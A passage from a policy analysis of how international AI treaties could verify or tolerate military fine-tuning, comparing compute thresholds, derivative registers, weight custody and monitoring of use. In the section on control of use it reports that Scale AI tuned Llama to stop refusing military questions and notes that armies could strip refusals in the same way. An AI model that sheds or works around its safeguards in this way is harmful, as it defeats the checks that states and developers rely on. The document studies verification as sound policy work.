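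*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a more intrusive method that has the same problem, software that examines every prompt and answer for forbidden uses. Because inference needs few chips, this would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. States would also be unlikely to allow it on a classified network. Informants and intelligence agencies are probably the best hope of finding undeclared copies, because both can work without the state's consent, though a government can punish informants severely when the programme is secret.

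### Weights that are already public

Enclaves cannot recall a model once its weights have been publicly available for download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still act at certain chokepoints, but developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

The benefit of keeping closed models in enclaves therefore depends on how far open models trail them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures come from benchmarks, so the gap on a particular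 military task could be wider or narrower. Laboratories also have stronger models they have not released.

If the gap stays at about three months, an army kept from using today's best public model by a perfect enclave could download a comparable one next spring. A treaty could lengthen the delay by banning the publication of new models above the compute threshold, but this would considerably harm researchers and companies that depend on open weights. It could still require each ministry to register the copies it runs of models already published. Inspectors could easily confirm that a registered hash matched the public file, but they could not tell how many unregistered copies the ministry had downloaded.

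## Whether a treaty can tolerate unmonitored military fine-tuning

A treaty body that regulates only large training runs has to tolerate most military fine-tuning because it won't detect it. To detect more, the body would need authority over derivative models, the custody of weights or the use of models. Each addition would require states to give up some secrecy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the treaty's purpose.

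### The cases side by side

The table compares six cases from earlier sections. A model counts as covered if its training exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Anthropic does not publish its training totals, but the Claude models involved almost certainly exceeded that limit.

| Case | Original and change | Compute for the change | Who could see it | Rule that would have reached it |
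|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | LLaMA-13B, fine-tuned | About 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per pass over the data (estimate) | Its developers, until they published a paper | None, because the original was too small |
| Defense Llama | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Not published | Scale AI and its customers, until Scale AI advertised it | Derivatives, if the original was the 70-billion-parameter version |
| "DeepSeek-70B", sought by a PLA laboratory | A Llama model, fine-tuned on R1's answers | About 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, if it used the same 4 billion tokens as R1's smaller students | Anyone could see the model; a tender revealed the military interest | Derivatives |
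| Qwen 3.5 to 3.7 (alleged) | Claude's answers, used as training data | Not known | Anthropic, through account records | Derivatives, if students inherit their teacher's status |
| Weapons projects in Yemen, Russia and China | Claude, unmodified | None for training; about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to run 100 million tokens on a model like R1 | Anthropic, through its own monitoring | Control of use |
| Claude Gov | Claude, tailored for government | Not published | Anthropic until delivery, then only the customer | Derivatives for the model, custody for its copies, control of use for operations |

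Where an estimate exists, the military adaptation used no more than about one five-hundredth of the draft treaty's compute limit. A count of training compute would have recorded some of the original models but none of the military adaptations. Outsiders learned of the adaptations from a paper, an advertisement, a tender, a supplier's logs and a lawsuit.

The table includes only cases that became public. A state that wanted to hide a military model would not have disclosed it, so the table may understate how much compute armed forces use for adaptation.

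### Telling military technology from civilian

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe tested the two concepts Hickey applied to AI, distinguishability and integration, on 24 weapon technologies. Because some of these changed over time, there were 29 cases, starting with firearms from 1520. They predicted that arms control would be hardest in a "dead zone" of low distinguishability and high integration, which includes cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

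Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's other military capabilities. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no security risk outside the civil nuclear programme. Vaynman and Volpe think this limited exposure is partly why states accepted such intrusive inspections.

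Satellites had no such isolation by the late 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle in the ban. American officials insisted that they would not use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet side to verify this. A general-purpose language model presents the same verification problem.

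Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Of the 29 cases, 23 strongly supported their theory, though they coded the cases themselves. They also left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, and language models arguably belong in that group. Their forecast for AI therefore goes beyond their data, although their reasoning is plausible.

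The forecast also covers controls on military AI. A compute threshold applies regardless of a training run's purpose, so it avoids much of the detection problem but not the disclosure problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can see, and biotechnology, which is spread through ordinary industry. A cluster is easy to find, but it may serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency. Records showing that a training run stayed below the threshold could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its chips.

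Inspectors have sometimes found a measurement that answers one narrow question. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two missiles as externally identical but with different warhead configurations. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted, with little disruption to military operations.

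Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour, and that methods for reading a model's inner workings are too immature to convince all experts. This is too pessimistic about tracing a model's descent, because comparing weights can show that one model came from another. But the comparison can't reveal a military purpose. Two copies of a model may have exactly the same weights even if one plans air strikes and the other answers customers' questions, whereas the two missiles differed inside.

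### Regulating training and tolerating tuning

The draft by Scher and colleagues, the clearest example of the narrowest design, bans large post-training runs and leaves small ones unmonitored. The Existential Risk Observatory has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a network of safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development. Ideally, the treaty would cover both civilian and military models. The group designed it to prevent loss of human control and left geopolitical risks out of its scope.

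The main argument for limiting inspections to large training runs is that they could start soon. Daley notes that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. A small fine-tuning run leaves far less evidence. Baker and colleagues warn that checking small-scale computing could mean intruding on modest clusters and even consumer hardware. They see leaving such computing unmonitored partly as a protection against government overreach, but add that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

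Arms control treaties have sometimes left out what inspectors cannot easily check. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. It ended their atmospheric tests, but both countries kept testing underground. A training-only treaty could similarly limit new frontier models while armed forces put more effort into fine-tuning the ones they have.

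This design also assumes that existing models are fairly safe to use. Scher and colleagues write that if a model could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but that judgement is now old. The cyber skills reported in Zhipu's newest open-weight model differ from the danger Scher and colleagues had in mind, but still weaken the case for leaving the use of finished models uncontrolled.

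### Extending authority to derivatives

No draft treaty discussed so far fully adopts the second design. A version of it could extend SB 1047's definition of a derivative to governments and add Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal that a student model inherit its teacher's status. Every holder, including a defence ministry, would declare each derivative of a covered model and name its parent. Small tuning runs would remain legal and need no approval.

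A duty to declare derivatives of covered models would be useful even though inspectors could not find most violations. Suppose an engineer tells a foreign government that an army has secretly tuned a covered model to select targets. The engineer's report would be evidence of a breach, whereas under a treaty that covered only training, the tuning would be embarrassing but legal. Other states could ask for an inspection, and inspectors could compare the tuned model's weights with those of the model it was suspected to come from.

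The deterrent would be modest. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programmes and interviews would reliably expose small-scale deployments, because so few people need to know about them. The rule would also miss ChatBIT, whose parent model is too small for the register. Including parent models of that size would add a great many civilian models to the register to cover a military model that was weak by current standards.

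A declaration gives other states information but does not limit how many military derivatives a state can build. A state could declare 500 and still comply fully. Rivals would know roughly how active its programme was, which might reassure them or prompt them to build as many themselves.

### Adding custody of weights

A custody rule would cover unmodified copies, which a narrow rule on derivatives might miss. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitor the centre closely. Baker and colleagues mention a stricter possibility, in which copies stay encrypted and only chips with built-in controls can decrypt them. This might let inspectors confirm that a frontier model had stayed contained and that they knew about all its uses, even small ones. Neither proposal is specific to military copies, so a custody rule for defence ministries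 is also a reconstruction.

If it worked well, custody of model weights would make declarations of derivatives believable. Nobody can fine-tune a model without access to its weights, so a complete record of access would show when someone might have made an undeclared version. Distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights, would still need a separate check.

A state would have to establish custody before the first copy left the enclave. Customs officers can detect nuclear material at a border by its radiation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they cannot detect chips this way. Weights are even harder to intercept, because a state can send them over a network. Custody would therefore mainly protect future closed models, and only until open ones caught up.

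### Adding control of use

Of the treaty designs, only control of use would cover the weapons projects that used Claude without modifying it. Scher and Thiergart argue that many policy goals depend on monitoring inference on all copies of a deployed model. They also suggest building models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for future ones.

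A model that refuses prohibited requests could work inside a classified network without sending users' questions to an inspector. But Scale AI tuned Llama to stop it from refusing military questions, and an army could do the same to a treaty-compliant model. The refusals would hold only if the treaty body also had custody of the weights and could confirm that nobody had changed them. Controlling use therefore depends on the more modest designs already working.

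States could instead regulate what military systems do. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this approach for technologies in the dead zone, because other states can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology behind it. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to ban autonomous weapons that act without human involvement. A rule on conduct would leave models and networks alone, but other states could respond only after a violation had done damage. It may also be hard to tell from a strike whether a person approved it. The approach would be of very little use for intelligence analysis, which may have no visible effect.

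### How the answer depends on the treaty's aim

States may sign the same limit for different reasons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists loss of control, the failure of mutual deterrence, catastrophic misuse and unemployment among the risks that signatories might want to reduce. Fine-tuning matters much more for some of these risks than for others.

If the aim is to stop ever more capable general models, a treaty can probably tolerate narrow tuning. The $900 run described earlier adds about 0.007 per cent to the compute used to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Under the scaling law behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 per cent rule, with its exponent of −0.15, the same amount of extra general training would reduce average error by only:

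0.15 × 0.007% ≈ 0.001%

Large reinforcement-learning runs differ from ordinary fine-tuning because they might add general abilities. A treaty with this aim should add up the compute used in successive runs, which the draft by Scher and colleagues does not clearly do. Such a treaty could then leave a ministry's ordinary fine-tuning alone.

A treaty meant to limit military advantage can't be so permissive about unmonitored fine-tuning. The same $900 run might give a navy a much better model for analyzing sonar, and thousands of such runs could change how an armed force works without any new frontier model. At a minimum, the treaty body would need states to declare derivatives and unmodified copies of models. To limit the advantage and not just learn about it, states would also have to agree on caps or forbidden uses.

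Fine-tuning is also a serious concern if the treaty aims to prevent catastrophic misuse, because removing a model's safeguards takes few resources and the person doing it may not work for any government. A register of the copies that ministries hold would hardly affect that person. Secure custody and thorough testing before a developer releases a model matter more for preventing misuse than later reports from armies.

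Daley describes a more modest agreement, in which rivals keep developing AI but warn each other of large training runs. Such an agreement could work despite unmonitored military fine-tuning as long as most unpleasant surprises came from new frontier models. Daley accepts that training compute will become a less reliable warning sign over time as models use more compute for inference.

Disputes are likely if the signatories never agree on the treaty's aim. One state might join to prevent superintelligence and regard its tuned targeting models as legal, while another might join to preserve the military balance and see the same models as cheating. India and the United States had this kind of disagreement over the word "peaceful", and neither changed its reading before India's 1974 nuclear test. If the signatories intend to tolerate military tuning, they should state that explicitly in the treaty.

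### Whether wider authority must consider purpose

If a treaty restricts how models are used after training, the treaty body must eventually ask what they are for. It would then lose the main benefit of a compute threshold, and states would go back to relabelling their military projects. A critic could raise this objection to all the wider designs, which follow models after training, but it does not apply to rules on derivatives and copies.

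A derivative rule depends on which model a file came from, and a custody rule on which machines hold it. Both would treat a hospital's tuned model and an army's the same way. The practical difficulty is the number of modified models that civilian developers publish. Exempting civilian derivatives would again make a model's status depend on its purpose. Limiting the register to copies held by governments would shorten it without anyone having to judge what a model is for, but an army could then leave its models with a private contractor. The rule would therefore have to include companies that run models for any part of a government, whether its tax office or its air force.

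A rule that ignores purpose can still produce evidence of it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, inspectors would see the training data for larger tuning runs. A register of derivatives would need only each model's hash, parent model and location, so this wider authority could reveal less about purpose than the draft's training rules do.

The register would still reveal some information. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports can expose a laboratory's pattern of work, especially when an adversary combines them with satellite images and hiring records. If a ministry registered forty new models in the week before a crisis, its rivals would notice. States could reduce this risk by reporting in batches on fixed dates, but warning would then come later.

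Baker and colleagues' hypothetical examples include one openly military rule, which would restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes. Inspectors might enforce it by limiting the use of weapons data in training. This requires judging purpose, and it would be easy to evade. Their methods could check a rule covering 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, even 1 per cent is 150 billion tokens, or 150 times the data in the $900 run.

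A rule on use that ignores purpose could only limit the total amount of inference, which would restrict popular chatbots and miss small weapons projects. A rule that singles out targeting has to define it. If a model summarises intercepted messages and an officer later uses the summary to choose a target, inspectors would have to decide whether the model was used for targeting, and they would need to know a good deal about the operation to do so.

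### Whether a major power would accept the wider designs

Plenty of evidence suggests that major powers would refuse to let others monitor their military fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to halt AI development, let alone to open its military networks. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two restrictions that the company had no technical means to enforce, so it is unlikely to give a foreign body more control.

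Daley adds that better monitoring may not help. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in other countries can use that doubt to demand more access, and the demand makes the fear of spying worse. A state that expected its lead in AI to be decisive would also have little reason to warn its rivals.

In reply, Finke points to the nuclear age. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that such strong beliefs about the danger led states to accept international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or a threat to sovereignty. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the major powers mostly agreed to have other countries inspected rather than themselves.

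Treaties between the two superpowers are a better guide. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and each side shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. The INF Treaty allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The inspectors could not enter the factories or the vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe explain that ending the inspections after a set period also limited what each side could learn about the other's forces. Major powers have therefore accepted intrusive checks on weapons, but at specified places and with firm limits.

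The objection is therefore much stronger against control of use than against a register of derivatives. No precedent suggests that the United States or China would let a rival read the questions their officers ask a model. A register would need something closer to the notice required under paragraph 14 for submarine fuel, without details of the military activity. Daley would also let the inspected state verify what the monitors had collected and kept. This probably would not satisfy an intelligence agency, but it is a smaller request than access to the network.

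A right to withdraw might make any of these designs easier to accept. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. This gives other states time to react if a departing state plans to train a larger model. It gives them much less protection against fine-tuning, which the state could finish on sixteen chips within a day of leaving.

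Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which increase transparency without imposing limits. The United States and China could begin by telling each other once a year how many covered models and derivatives their armed forces run, without naming them. Neither could verify the other's figure at first, but each could compare it with what its own intelligence agencies had found.
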